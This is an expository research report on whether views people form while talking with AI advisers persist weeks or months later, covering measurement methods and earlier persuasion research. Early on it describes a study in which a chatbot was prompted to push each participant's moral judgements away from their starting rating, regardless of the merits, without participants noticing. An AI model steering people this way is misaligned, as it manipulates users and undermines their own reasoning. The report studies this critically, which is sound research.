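# Do conclusions reached with an AI adviser last once the adviser is gone?

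## The question and how durability is measured

People increasingly discuss factual, political and moral questions with AI advisers. An AI adviser here means any AI system that a person talks to while forming a view, whether or not someone has told it to persuade. Experiments have shown that these conversations change minds. This report examines whether people still hold the new view weeks or months later, when they face the question without the AI, and what it would mean if they did.

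*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 participants in Hong Kong. Each participant discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that the researchers had prompted to shift moral judgements, and four with a control chatbot that kept to non-moral talk. Participants rated the immorality of each scenario on a nine-point scale before and after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the scenarios again, without the chatbot, 14 to 16 days later. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was above the midpoint of the scale, and for strictness when it was below. For example, a participant might rate a manager's promotion of his poorly performing relative 8 at first, 6 after talking to the chatbot, and 6 again two weeks later. Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued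 for, and had not moved back two weeks later.

The persuasive chatbot pushed participants in a direction that depended on their starting position, regardless of the merits of the case. Such a change is hard to count as learning, even if it lasts. Asking participants would not have revealed this influence, because they rated the persuasive and control chatbots about equally convincing.

Whether such conclusions last matters for proposals that humanity should reflect on its values with AI help. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives higher priority to AI applications that support wisdom, cooperation and reflection. The philosopher Will MacAskill, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, favours AI systems with prosocial drives over systems that promote a particular moral view, and suggests that developers could train them to help users reflect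 on their values. *The Long (Self-)Correction* is more doubtful and argues that humans have flaws, such as the lack of a workable moral framework, that more thinking time and sincere AI help may not repair. On any of these views, someone will eventually have to judge whether people who settled on a conclusion after long conversations with AI learned something or were steered.

### What a follow-up asks people to do

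The simplest follow-up is to have participants answer the same question again without AI, and without asking them to reason through it afresh. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this method on a large scale in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their participants rated British policy positions before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. Each attitude score was the average of three items scored from 0 to 100. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants answered the same three items again for every issue they had discussed.

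Unassisted performance on new tasks is a different measurement, because participants have to apply what they took away to material they have not seen before. An AI can correct particular beliefs while people become worse at judging for themselves, as happened in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025). With an AI's help, participants judged misinformation more accurately, by 21 percentage points on average. By the fourth week, however, their accuracy on new items that they judged alone, straight after using the AI, had fallen by 15.3 points.

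In an unassisted reconsideration, the participant works through the question again without AI, weighing reasons and objections. The woman in the example would have to set out the best case for and against the manager before giving a number, and the researcher would record both her reasoning and the number. If she only re-rated the manager and went back to 8, the analyst would record decay, meaning that the change had shrunk over time. Her reasoning could show that she went back to 8 because she found a flaw in the chatbot's argument. In that case she has forgotten nothing, and the conversation may have improved her understanding of her original view.

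Most studies measure re-rating at most, and many do not measure even that. *Talk2AI* (2026), which describes a dataset of conversations held over four weeks, notes that existing work often looks only at shifts immediately after a single exposure. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), one such study with 1,035 participants, says that only a later follow-up could distinguish durable revision from transient compliance. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, come a little closer to measuring reconsideration. Their 124 participants discussed twenty moral dilemmas with a large language model built to argue from either moral rules or consequences, then judged the same dilemmas alone two weeks later. Judging a dilemma takes some thought, but participants had already discussed these ones, and the researchers computed each participant's score from the verdicts.

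Two participants can give the same rating even if one understands the grounds for it and the other merely accepts it. Suppose the woman can explain, two weeks on, that favouritism is wrong mainly because it harms better candidates, and that the scenario mentions no better candidate. If she is given a new case in which the relative beats a stronger colleague to the job, she returns to a harsh rating. If she is told that staff will lose faith in promotions either way, she has a reply, or admits that the point should raise her rating a little. She understands the grounds because she can state the reasons, explain how they support the conclusion, apply them to new cases and answer objections. Suppose another participant also answers 6, but remembers only that the chatbot seemed well informed and said the matter was not so serious. This participant merely accepts the conclusion, because she holds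 it on a source's endorsement and can do none of those things.

The two women would give the same answer on a re-rating. Lyu and colleagues take persistence over two weeks as a sign that participants had internalised the arguments, as opposed to public compliance, in which people change their answers but keep their old opinion. Persistence is evidence against compliance, since someone who was only being agreeable has little reason to stay agreeable two weeks later. But the woman who took the chatbot's word for it was also sincere, so a stable rating doesn't show whether she understood the argument or deferred to its source.

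### The retention ratio

Even the modest question of how much of a change survives needs some care with arithmetic. The usual summary is the retention ratio, which is the treatment effect at follow-up divided by the immediate treatment effect, with both measured against a control group and in the same participants. An invented example, with agreement scored from 0 to 100:

| Group | Before | Right after | At follow-up |
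|---|---|---|---|
| Treated (talked with the AI about the issue) | 60 | 72 | 66 |
| Control (talked about something else) | 60 | 62 | 63 |

Right after the conversation, the treated group has risen by 12 points and the control group by 2, so the effect is 10 points. At follow-up the rises are 6 and 3, so the effect is 3 points. Retention is 3 divided by 10, or 30%. Someone who looked only at the treated group would divide 6 by 12 and report 50%.

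Hackenburg and colleagues calculated retention by dividing the later effect by the initial one. In the conversations for which they had follow-up answers, the AI's effect relative to control was 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points five to ten months later, which they report as 14% retention. For human persuaders, the effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, or 5% retention. These ratios are imprecise. The confidence interval around the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so if the 12.9 is treated as exact, the AI's retention could range from 3% to about 26%. The human figure is even less precise, because its interval includes zero and the initial effect is smaller. The researchers therefore claim only that the AI retained at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did.

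A ratio also means little without the delay at which it was measured. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect was still evident after one month. This result and the 14% can't be joined into a decay curve, because they come from separate experiments that used different sets of AI models. The absolute size of the effect matters as well, since an intervention that retains all of a very small effect may leave people less changed than one that retains a seventh of a large effect.

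### What distorts the measurement

The control group in the invented example drifted upwards by 3 points without anyone trying to persuade it. Real groups drift too, because people get used to a questionnaire, the news changes their opinions, and answering a question may itself prompt some thought. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) gave about 200 of their 400 participants a structured conversation with an AI about intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. These participants' scores rose by 0.26 on a seven-point scale, but scores also rose by 0.073 among participants who spent the same time talking about something unrelated. More than a quarter of the raw increase therefore had nothing to do with the treatment.

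The remedy is to subtract the control group's change at every measurement, which can change the conclusion. Teng and colleagues report that their effect grew over the two weeks. Their index of movement in the chatbot's intended direction nearly doubled, from 0.087 to 0.158, but the same index also rose for the control conversations, from −0.020 to 0.030. The difference between the two therefore rose by only about a fifth, from 0.107 to 0.128, and they found no significant change between the rating right after the conversation and the one two weeks later when they tested for it directly.

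Dropout can make an adviser's effect look more durable than it is. If participants who resented a persuasive chatbot skip the follow-up, the treated people who return will disproportionately be those who liked what they heard. Researchers call this differential attrition, and the first check is to compare return rates between groups. Even when the rates are similar, different sorts of people may be missing from each group. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, when they followed up with people who had discussed the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk with an AI a month earlier. The return rates were 85.7% in the treated group and 81.6% in the control groups, a difference that was not statistically significant. But on one of the belief measures, treated people who returned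 had been less conspiratorial straight after the conversation than treated people who did not, while in the control groups those who returned had been more conspiratorial than those who did not.

Costello and colleagues gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones. With these weights, the later difference between groups in general conspiracy belief shrank from 3.3 points to 2.3 and was no longer significant. They also calculated Lee bounds, which give a lowest and a highest plausible effect. The method trims the group with the higher return rate until the rates match, once by removing its highest answers and once by removing its lowest. Hackenburg and colleagues, who got back about 69% of the participants in their attitude studies, used both methods and found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders held.

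A blunter option is to assume that everyone who dropped out went back to their original view. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recontacted participants more than a month after conversations about the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, and 16.05% did not return. When the researchers made this assumption about them, the estimated share of the change in candidate preference that survived fell from 34% to 25%. The method works only if the follow-up repeats an earlier question, so Costello and colleagues could not use it for their follow-up, which asked about a later event.

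An effect can also appear to decay when it hasn't. Suppose an AI shifts opinion by exactly 5 points on each of ten topics, but sampling noise makes the measured effects range from 1 to 9. A researcher who follows up only the topic that scored 9 will probably measure about 5 the second time and report 56% retention, even though the extra 4 points were noise. The same bias arises, less visibly, when a team runs a follow-up only after a striking first result. Researchers can avoid it by deciding on the follow-up before seeing the immediate effects, or by recontacting everyone regardless of those effects. Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered their follow-up in advance, but they invited all participants back, including those who had talked with unimpressive human persuaders.

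Selecting participants by their starting views can produce a related error. Someone who rates a scenario 8 partly by chance will tend to give a lower rating next time, with or without a chatbot. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot pushed people with high ratings toward lower ones. Their control scenarios mixed high and low first ratings, with an average near the middle of the scale, so this drift would largely have cancelled out in the control results. Teng and colleagues report supplementary analyses that rule out this explanation. A cleaner design would randomize the direction of the push.

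Memory has the opposite effect and inflates retention. A participant who recalls answering 72 may enter 72 again to be consistent or to finish the survey quickly. A control group doesn't correct for this, because the treated participants are remembering a number that the conversation had already changed. A longer gap or different questions would help. Lyu and colleagues chose a two-week gap partly so that fewer answers would carry over from memory, and they used twenty dilemmas, which are harder to remember than a single rating. Two weeks seems short for forgetting a vivid dilemma that the participant had already judged twice, but after five to ten months hardly anyone will remember their earlier rating.

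Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain effects that last for months. Costello and colleagues cite earlier work that found little of this behaviour in anonymous online studies, and add that participants are unlikely to remember after one or two months what the researchers were hoping for. This is a reasonable argument, but a survey that repeats the original questions may also remind participants of the original occasion. If eagerness to please inflated the immediate effect and then wore off, the ratio understates how well the real changes in opinion lasted. Researchers can reduce the problem by concealing the purpose of the study and by measuring behaviour that requires participants to give something up. In one of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give part of a £1 bonus to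 charity, and about four and a half months later offered them a new bonus and a new choice.

### When a study finds no significant decay

Reports of durable change often rest on a statistical test that did not detect a decline. This can happen because nothing declined or because the study was too small to detect the decline. The confidence interval helps distinguish these cases. Mahjabin and Baten found an effect of 0.187 points both right after the conversation and two weeks later, and describe it as persisting "without detectable decay". Their estimate of the loss is practically zero, but its confidence interval extends to a loss of 0.091 points, so the data are compatible both with full retention and with losing about half the effect in two weeks.

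Describing an effect as "stable" can mislead, as the results of Lyu and colleagues show. Among participants who had talked with the model that argued from consequences, the later drop in consequence-based judgement was not significant (p = 0.116), and the researchers call the effect stable. Yet over the same two weeks, the gap between their two groups on this measure narrowed by about a quarter, from 0.98 standard deviations to 0.73. On rule-based judgement, the gap narrowed from 0.90 to 0.53, and the drop within the relevant group was significant. Showing that one kind of moral view lasts better than the other would require a direct comparison of the two declines, because one can be significant and the other not even if they don't differ reliably.

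A non-significant difference at follow-up does not show that an effect has vanished. For example, Lin and colleagues compared their randomly assigned groups at follow-up and found a difference in candidate preference equal to 26% of the original effect, which was not significantly different from zero. A faded effect is smaller and there are fewer people left to measure it in, so a study that could easily detect the original change may be unable to detect what remains.

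### The persistence coefficient

Lin and colleagues had anticipated this weakness and planned a different analysis, which other researchers have since taken up. It leaves the groups aside and looks at individuals, asking whether the people who moved furthest during the conversation are also the people who stand furthest from their old view at follow-up. The regression is:

later change = b₀ + b₁ × immediate change + b₂ × starting view

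The persistence coefficient, b₁, relates the change in a participant's view at follow-up to the change during the conversation, both measured from the view beforehand. Lin and colleagues estimated it at 0.34 for candidate preference, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.44. If two participants began with the same view and one moved 10 points more than the other during the conversation, the expected gap between them a month later is about 3.4 points.

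The equation includes the starting view because an error in someone's first answer affects both measured changes. Someone whose first answer was accidentally too low will seem to have risen at both later measurements, and this alone makes the two changes correlate. When Lin and colleagues left the starting view out, the coefficient for Harris supporters' likelihood of voting rose from 0.39 to 0.55.

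The method is attractive for its statistical power. Lin and colleagues simulated 400 combinations of effect size, noise and decay. Comparing groups at follow-up typically detected the surviving effect in 41% of them, while the persistence coefficient was significant in 85%.

The persistence coefficient, however, counts movement from any cause, in the control group as well as the treated group, so it is not a treatment effect. The researchers assigned conversations at random, but not how far each person would move. An invented example shows how much the coefficient can differ from retention of the treatment effect. Suppose that being asked about an issue leads half of all participants to settle 10 points higher and the other half 10 points lower, and that these shifts last. Talking with the AI adds another 10 points for everyone in the treated group, but this addition is gone by follow-up.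 The treatment effect has dropped from 10 to 0, so retention is zero. Yet people who moved up more at first still tend to score higher at follow-up, and with two groups of equal size the persistence coefficient is 0.8.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational. They argue that a confounding factor would have to affect the answers after the conversation and at follow-up but not the answer before it, and that the first two measurements were only about eight minutes apart. An intervening news story is therefore unlikely, but other things could have happened in those eight minutes. For example, a participant could have thought seriously about the question for the first time. A useful check is to test whether the treatment is associated with later views beyond what the immediate change accounts for. In the invented case, this remaining association would be minus 10 points,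 and the analyst would know that something was wrong.

Costello and colleagues ran this check on their follow-up, which asked about a church shooting in Michigan some weeks after Kirk's death, and found no significant association of that kind. By the persistence coefficient, 12% of the change in people's beliefs about the Kirk killing was still visible in their beliefs about the church shooting. The randomly assigned groups differed by less than half a point on a 100-point scale, with an interval from 3.3 points in one direction to 2.4 in the other. Costello and colleagues treat the persistence result as only suggestive because it lacks the support of random assignment.

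## How quickly persuasion between people fades, and what slows it

Whether 14% or 40% of an AI adviser's effect is a lot to retain depends on how long other kinds of persuasion last, which varies widely. One campaign's television ads lost all their measurable effect within about a week, while a single ten-minute doorstep conversation changed attitudes for at least three months.

### Television advertising

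In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let researchers experiment with about $2 million of its television and radio advertising. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports the results. The researchers randomised when the ads started in 18 media markets, as well as the volume of television ads, and surveyed randomly chosen voters in each market every day, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL. Perry's standing with voters was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the television ads ran. The effect in the following week was −0.17 points, so no measurable effect remained.

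Because the ads' timing was random, other news is unlikely to explain the rise and fall. But the weekly figures can't show whether the effect faded over six days or overnight. The main ad showed sweeping landscapes and ordinary Texans while Perry said how proud he was of the state. That gave viewers little to think about, and the effect might have lasted longer if the ad had made an argument.

*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) measured how the effect of campaign ads on voters faded from day to day. It matched records of the ads shown in the 75 largest American media markets to telephone interviews with about 12,000 people during the 2000 presidential campaign. The survey reached different people each day, so the researchers could compare voters whose local stations had just aired more ads for one candidate with voters whose stations had done so days or weeks earlier.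 Per viewing, ads from the day of the interview had 38 times the effect of ads from the previous six weeks. The researchers estimated that half the effect disappeared in about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, this half-life was only one to two days.

Campaigns chose where to advertise in these elections, so these results, unlike the Texas results, depend on statistical controls. It is reassuring that the presidential ads had no effect on the 7% of respondents who watched no television news, and who had probably seen few of the ads.

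A large immediate effect did not mean a lasting one. For the same advantage in advertising, the same-day effect in the 2006 races was about five times that in the presidential race, but it faded faster. Ads with short-lived effects still mattered because people voted on opinions they might not have held a week later. When Hill and colleagues looked at actual votes in 2000, ads from the day before the election had about 28 times the effect, per viewing, of earlier ones.

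The half-life also depended on which curve the researchers fitted to the presidential data. It was 11 days with an exponential curve, which falls by a fixed proportion each day, and 2 days with a power curve, which drops steeply and then flattens. The table includes values for both curves, taking the power curve as (1 + days)^−0.62, which matches the decay rate and half-life that Hill and colleagues report.

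| Days since the ad | Effect left, exponential curve | Effect left, power curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 51% |
| 7 | 64% | 28% |
| 14 | 41% | 19% |
| 42 | 7% | 10% |

The power and exponential curves nearly agree at six weeks but differ by more than a factor of two at one week, so an experiment with a single follow-up can't show which is right. On the power curve, about two-thirds of the effect left after one month remains after two, compared with about 15% on the exponential curve. The presidential data better fitted the power kind of curve, which falls steeply and then flattens. If views formed in conversation decay in the same way, whatever survives the first month may last quite a while.

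### A conversation on the doorstep

Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, found that persuasion did not collapse as it had in Texas. In their experiment, 56 canvassers made unannounced visits to voters in the Miami area and talked with them for about ten minutes. The canvassers asked voters to explain their views on protecting transgender people from discrimination and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked voters about a time when someone had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see how it resembled what transgender people experience. At the end, voters said whether the conversation had changed their minds. A randomly chosen placebo group talked about recycling instead.

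Across both groups, 501 people came to the door, and 385 of them answered a survey three months later. The surveys looked like general university opinion research, with dozens of unrelated questions, so few participants would have connected them with the canvassers. The conversations made voters about 10 points more positive on a feeling thermometer, a scale on which people rate how warmly they feel toward a group. The treated group also scored higher than the placebo group on a broader index of acceptance after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months.

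The first of these surveys came three days after the conversation, so we can't calculate what share of the immediate effect lasted. If the effect followed the power curve above, more than half of it would have gone by the third day. The effect of the canvassing may therefore have shrunk considerably before anyone measured it, and its stability from day three onwards is not comparable with a retention ratio whose baseline was measured minutes after a conversation with an AI.

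The effect on support for a local law against discrimination appeared only after the researchers changed the survey question, so it may have been there from the start. After three days and three weeks, the treated and placebo groups did not differ in their support. The researchers suspected that many people in the placebo group did not know the word "transgender", so they defined it from the six-week survey onwards. In that survey, the treated group was 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3, and after three months it was 0.30 points more supportive.

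Persuasion can last even without a personal encounter. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found that reading an opinion piece moved people's views on its topic by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effects lasted at least a month.

### Fact-checks and a withdrawn claim

Corrections of false claims have a mixed record. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, ran eight experiments during the last months of the 2020 US election, with 17,629 participants by the corrected count. For each topic, participants saw nothing, a false claim, or the false claim followed by a PolitiFact fact-check. The fact-checks immediately lowered belief in the claims by an average of 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with seeing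 the claim alone. The article reported that 66% of this effect was still detectable after one week and 50% after more than two weeks.

*Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* corrects both percentages, which came from an earlier version of the analysis, to 48.9% and 34.3%. It also withdraws the claim that effects remain detectable after more than two weeks. The only statistical support for that claim came from a model that used answers from the one-week survey because of a copying mistake in the code. With the right answers, the interval around the 34.3% runs from −7% to 76%, so the data are compatible with anything from a complete loss of the effect to about three-quarters of it surviving.

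Only six of the topics had the later follow-up. For one, a claim that Donald Trump had said "Good" about the separation of children, the correction had lost almost none of its effect. For the other five, the researchers could no longer detect an effect. The conclusion in the errata that these five corrections did not survive is too strong, because the smaller samples at that stage could easily have missed a reduced effect, although two of the five estimates are in the opposite direction to the expected effect.

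These percentages are also not shares of the 10.5 points, because the later surveys compare people who saw a false claim and its correction with people who saw neither. The researchers had no uncorrected group left to follow because, for ethical reasons, they showed the fact-check at the end of the first survey to everyone who had seen only the false claim.

Other experiments have found that similar shares of the effect last. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) tested fact-checks in four countries and recontacted participants in three. In those three, 40% of the effect remained after two weeks, according to Coppock and colleagues. A study of COVID-19 corrections in ten countries found that 39% remained after the same interval, but another, in the United States and Britain, found no lasting effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*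 reported that 36% to 42% of the effect of political conversations with AI remained after about twice as long, which is close to the 39% and 40% for fact-checks. The comparison is rough, since political attitudes and factual beliefs may fade at different speeds.

### Why careful thought might make a view last

Psychologists have mostly explained these differences by what people do with a message when they receive it. In the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, elaboration means thinking about the content of a message. Someone who finds the topic engaging examines the arguments and forms a view by comparing them with what she already knows. Someone less interested goes by cues, such as the number of arguments or the credibility of the source. Both may give the same answer straight afterwards, but the model predicts that the view formed by careful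 thought will last longer.

The proposed reason is that thinking links the new view to other things in memory, which can later remind the person of it. In the earlier example, a manager promoted his poorly performing relative. A participant who worked out that favouritism is wrong mainly because it harms better candidates may think of this whenever a good colleague misses a promotion. If she noticed only that the chatbot seemed well informed, her new view depends on her remembering that.

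Some evidence supports the prediction, though less than its fame suggests. Hill and colleagues cite a review that supports it, but they note that it covered few studies, some of which had validity problems. They also describe an experiment by Chong and Druckman on attitudes to urban growth. Strong arguments changed opinions, but most of the change had gone 21 days later, except among the few participants who scored highest on a test of how much they enjoy effortful thinking. The researchers could not randomly assign people to enjoy thinking, so the change may have lasted in this group because they knew more about planning or read more about it during those three weeks.

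An effect that is still larger after a week has not necessarily decayed more slowly. In the fact-check experiments, people who enjoy thinking spent longer reading the fact-checks and changed their beliefs more than others did. A week later, the effect on them was still larger, but it had shrunk for everyone. If the effect on an attentive reader falls from 16 points to 8 while the effect on an inattentive reader falls from 8 to 4, both have retained half.

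In *Cognitive Learning and Cognitive Response* (1968), the psychologist Anthony Greenwald argued that people remember their own thoughts about a message better than the message itself. A reader who meets an argument with "that happened to my sister" or "but who pays for it?" will remember this reaction after forgetting the argument. The usual view was that people change their minds to the extent that they take in and remember the arguments. Greenwald called this view reasonable and noted that nobody had opposed it in print, but on his account two readers can learn the same argument equally well and end up on opposite sides because they reacted to it differently.

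On Greenwald's account, a change of opinion should last longer when people produce the arguments themselves. Watts (1967) compared students who wrote arguments for a position with students who read a persuasive text. The two groups changed their opinions by similar amounts at first, but six weeks later the writers had kept more of the change. They were also more likely to have talked or read about the topic in the meantime. The experiment is good evidence that writing prolongs a change of opinion, but it doesn't show why. The writers may have remembered their own reasons, felt committed to what they had written, or found new support during those six weeks.

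A conversation with an AI adviser falls between these conditions. The participant types replies and objections, which is more than a television viewer does, but the AI usually supplies most of the arguments. On Greenwald's account, what the AI wrote would be a poor guide to what the participant will remember, and her own messages should be a better one.

People can also keep a view they formed through careful thought after they forget their reasons for it. Hill and colleagues describe a theory in which people sometimes keep a running tally, adjusting their overall opinion with each piece of information and storing only the result. In a study by Lodge and colleagues, participants read the policy positions of fictitious candidates and evaluated the candidates after a delay. Their evaluations reflected all the positions they had read, including those they could no longer recall. A participant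 who had forgotten the positions could no longer defend her opinion, even though she had based it on relevant information. When another researcher spread the same kind of information over several weeks, the newest item dominated people's evaluations, so the tally may matter less outside the laboratory.

### Remembering the verdict

If a view depends on something in memory, forgetting should undo it. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*. Their 612 participants rated 16 false and 16 true claims from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). About two-thirds then read a correction or confirmation of each claim, with an explanation and a reputable source, while a control group did not. All participants rated the claims again immediately and one month later. Those who had read the corrections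 also reported whether the researchers had told them each claim was true or false.

The researchers measured how far each person's belief in the false claims had returned with an index:

belief regression = (rating after a month − rating right after) ÷ (rating before − rating right after)

Someone who goes from 7 to 1 after the corrections and is back at 4 a month later scores 3 divided by 6, or 0.5, meaning that half of the correction's effect has gone. Differences in memory accounted for 66% of the variation between people in this index, after an adjustment for measurement error.

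Participants may also return to a false belief because they remember that the researchers called it false but have decided that the researchers were mistaken. Swire-Thompson and colleagues call this dissenting. Its rate stayed about the same over the month, while the rate of forgetting quadrupled, so people probably did not go back to their old beliefs mainly because they had found flaws in the corrections.

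People's beliefs could also affect their answers to the memory question. Someone who has slipped back into believing that the mercury in vaccines is harmful may guess that the researchers told her so. The researchers varied whether the memory question or the belief question came first, and the order made no difference, but a person can guess from her belief without having just stated it. Experiments with reminders offer a better test of whether memory affects belief, because researchers decide who receives one. Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment in which reminders of corrections made beliefs more accurate. Kemp and colleagues (2024) note that the benefit of reminders depends partly on whether they help people remember that someone corrected the claim. Forgetting corrections therefore probably explains some of the return to false beliefs, though perhaps not the full 66%.

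The participants only had to remember a verdict. The correction about vaccines explained that one type of mercury builds up in the body, while the type in vaccines leaves it quickly. A participant could forget this explanation, remember only "false", and still have an accurate belief a month later. The correction would count as successful even though she merely accepts its conclusion.

### Reasoning backwards from a lasting view

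The elaboration likelihood model predicts that careful thought makes a new view more likely to last, but a view that lasted did not necessarily come from careful thought. Suppose 100 people change their minds after talking with an AI adviser, 20 because they worked through the arguments and 80 because the adviser seemed knowledgeable. A month later, 12 of the 20 and 16 of the 80 still hold the new view. Careful thought tripled the chance that a view lasted, from 20% to 60%, yet 16 of the 28 people with lasting views never worked through the arguments. If 60 of the 100 had done so, the same survival rates would leave 44 people with lasting views, 36 of whom had thought carefully. We can't distinguish these situations from a follow-up rating, because it doesn't show how many people thought carefully in the first place.

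Hill and colleagues come close to this inference when they attribute the rapid early loss in their decay curves to people who formed an opinion from whatever came to mind, and the small lasting remainder to people who had processed the ads with more effort. But they did not measure how anyone processed the ads. They took the form of these curves from research on forgetting, where psychologists had fitted them to memory for simple material such as nonsense syllables. A steep drop followed by a long tail can therefore appear even when there are no arguments to think about.

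Broockman and Kalla are more cautious, saying they cannot be certain that the effects lasted because the canvassers used techniques meant to provoke effortful thinking. Their experiment compared the whole conversation with a talk about recycling. To isolate the effect of the thinking, they would have needed a third group that received the same information from the same canvassers without being prompted to reflect.

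A view can also last because messages keep arriving. Hill and colleagues point out that the effect of a presidential debate may seem durable only because the news keeps reporting who won. Similarly, a participant in a study of AI advisers might ask a chatbot about the question again at home before the follow-up. Even if she answers the survey without AI, her answers don't show whether her view would have lasted a month without it.

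From the 1950s to the 1970s, psychologists tried to make changes of opinion last, and Hill and colleagues report that their methods often worked. Some methods, such as having people write out their reactions, plausibly made them think. Others did not obviously do so, such as repeating the message, delivering it in a "gruff and stern" voice, or telling participants that their peers had found it convincing. Kelman and Hovland (1953) reminded people at the later test that the message had come from a credible source, which gave them a reason to go on agreeing but no new reason to think the conclusion true.

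## The sleeper effect and doubts about the source

Kelman and Hovland gave these reminders to investigate an odd finding from the Second World War that a film's influence on soldiers seemed to grow with time. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield had surveyed soldiers five days or nine weeks after showings of the US Army's *Why We Fight* films. The gap in opinion between soldiers who had watched the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks, as Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) recount in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield reported this in 1949 and called it a sleeper effect. One of their four explanations was that people forget the source of information sooner than the information itself, so their doubts about a suspect source wear off. The study couldn't test this explanation because it compared viewers with non-viewers and did not vary the source.

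Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave participants articles on four topics, including antihistamines and atomic submarines, and attributed each article to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. For antihistamines, the source was a medical journal or a popular picture magazine. According to *The Sleeper Effect*, a Macmillan textbook figure based on their data, the trustworthy sources were more persuasive at first, but four weeks later the source no longer mattered. Much of this convergence came from the articles with trustworthy sources losing influence. Agreement with the articles from untrustworthy sources rose on all four topics, by 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations in Kumkale and Albarracín's calculations, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

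### Absolute and relative sleeper effects

Researchers now separate two patterns that both make an untrustworthy source look better with time. In an absolute sleeper effect, people who distrusted the message at first come to agree with it more. In a relative sleeper effect, the distrusted message merely loses less influence than a trusted one. In this invented example, people rate their agreement with an article's conclusion from 0 to 100:

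| Group | Right after | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Trusted source | 62 | 55 |
| Distrusted source, relative sleeper effect | 54 | 54 |
| Distrusted source, absolute sleeper effect | 50 | 55 |

In the relative case, the difference between the two sources shrinks from 8 points to 1, although nobody who distrusted the article becomes more persuaded. In the absolute case, the article has no effect at first and an effect of 5 points later. The retention ratio is undefined in the absolute case because it divides by the immediate effect, which is zero.

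A rise counts as an absolute sleeper effect only if it is larger than any rise among people who read nothing. The starting point also matters, because if the distrusted article annoyed people so much that their agreement dropped from 50 to 45, a return to 50 would only mean the annoyance had passed.

### Why doubts might fade before arguments

Most of Hovland and Weiss's participants could still name the source at the follow-up, so forgetting the source did not explain the results. The researchers proposed dissociation instead. A participant still knows that she read about antihistamines in a picture magazine, but when someone asks her opinion of them, she recalls the arguments without recalling the magazine. In Hovland's words, quoted in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988), people may "remember what was said without thinking about who said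 it".

If the dissociation explanation is right, a reminder of the source should bring the doubts back. Kelman and Hovland reminded some participants of an untrustworthy source just before the later survey. Agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations among these participants and rose by 0.11 among those not reminded. Both changes are in the predicted directions, but neither is significant by itself. The memory evidence is also weaker than it looks, because Hovland and Weiss pooled the answers about sources across all four topics. Kumkale and Albarracín count at most two marginal sleeper effects among these topics, and people may have forgotten the source mainly on those two.

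Pratkanis and colleagues favour a different explanation, differential decay. In their account, a discounting cue, meaning information that makes people distrust a message, acts like a second message that pushes the other way, but its effect fades faster. Suppose an article raises agreement by 10 points and a warning about it lowers agreement by 10, so agreement doesn't change at first. Six weeks later, the article's effect has shrunk to 4 points and the warning's to 1, leaving agreement 3 points higher than at the start. If both had shrunk to 4, agreement would not have changed.

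On this account the order matters, because information tends to last longer when people receive it first. A warning that follows the article should therefore fade sooner than the article does. A warning that comes first should last longer, and it may also stop readers from paying attention to the arguments or make them look for faults from the start. The article would then have little effect even after the warning faded.

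### Attempts to produce the effect reliably

For decades researchers often failed to find an absolute sleeper effect. Gillig and Greenwald (1974) ran seven tests with 656 participants and found only the relative kind. Capon and Hulbert (1973), in their review *The Sleeper Effect*, concluded that the effect appeared only under restrictive conditions and in people with particular personality traits.

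Gruder and colleagues (1978) argued in *Empirical tests of the absolute sleeper effect* that most earlier experiments had not tested the effect fairly. They set out four requirements for a fair test. The message must be persuasive on its own, and the discounting cue must at first cancel its effect completely. People must later stop connecting the cue with the message, and they must do so while the message still has some influence. In their own experiments, participants read an argument against a four-day working week and underlined its main points. They then read a note saying that the argument was false, rated how trustworthy its source was, and gave their opinion.

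This worked when the warning was strong enough. In one experiment, the warning left readers of one message no more persuaded than people who had read nothing, and their agreement later rose by 0.44 standard deviations. Another message in that experiment, about traffic rules, persuaded readers somewhat despite the warning, and their agreement did not rise later.

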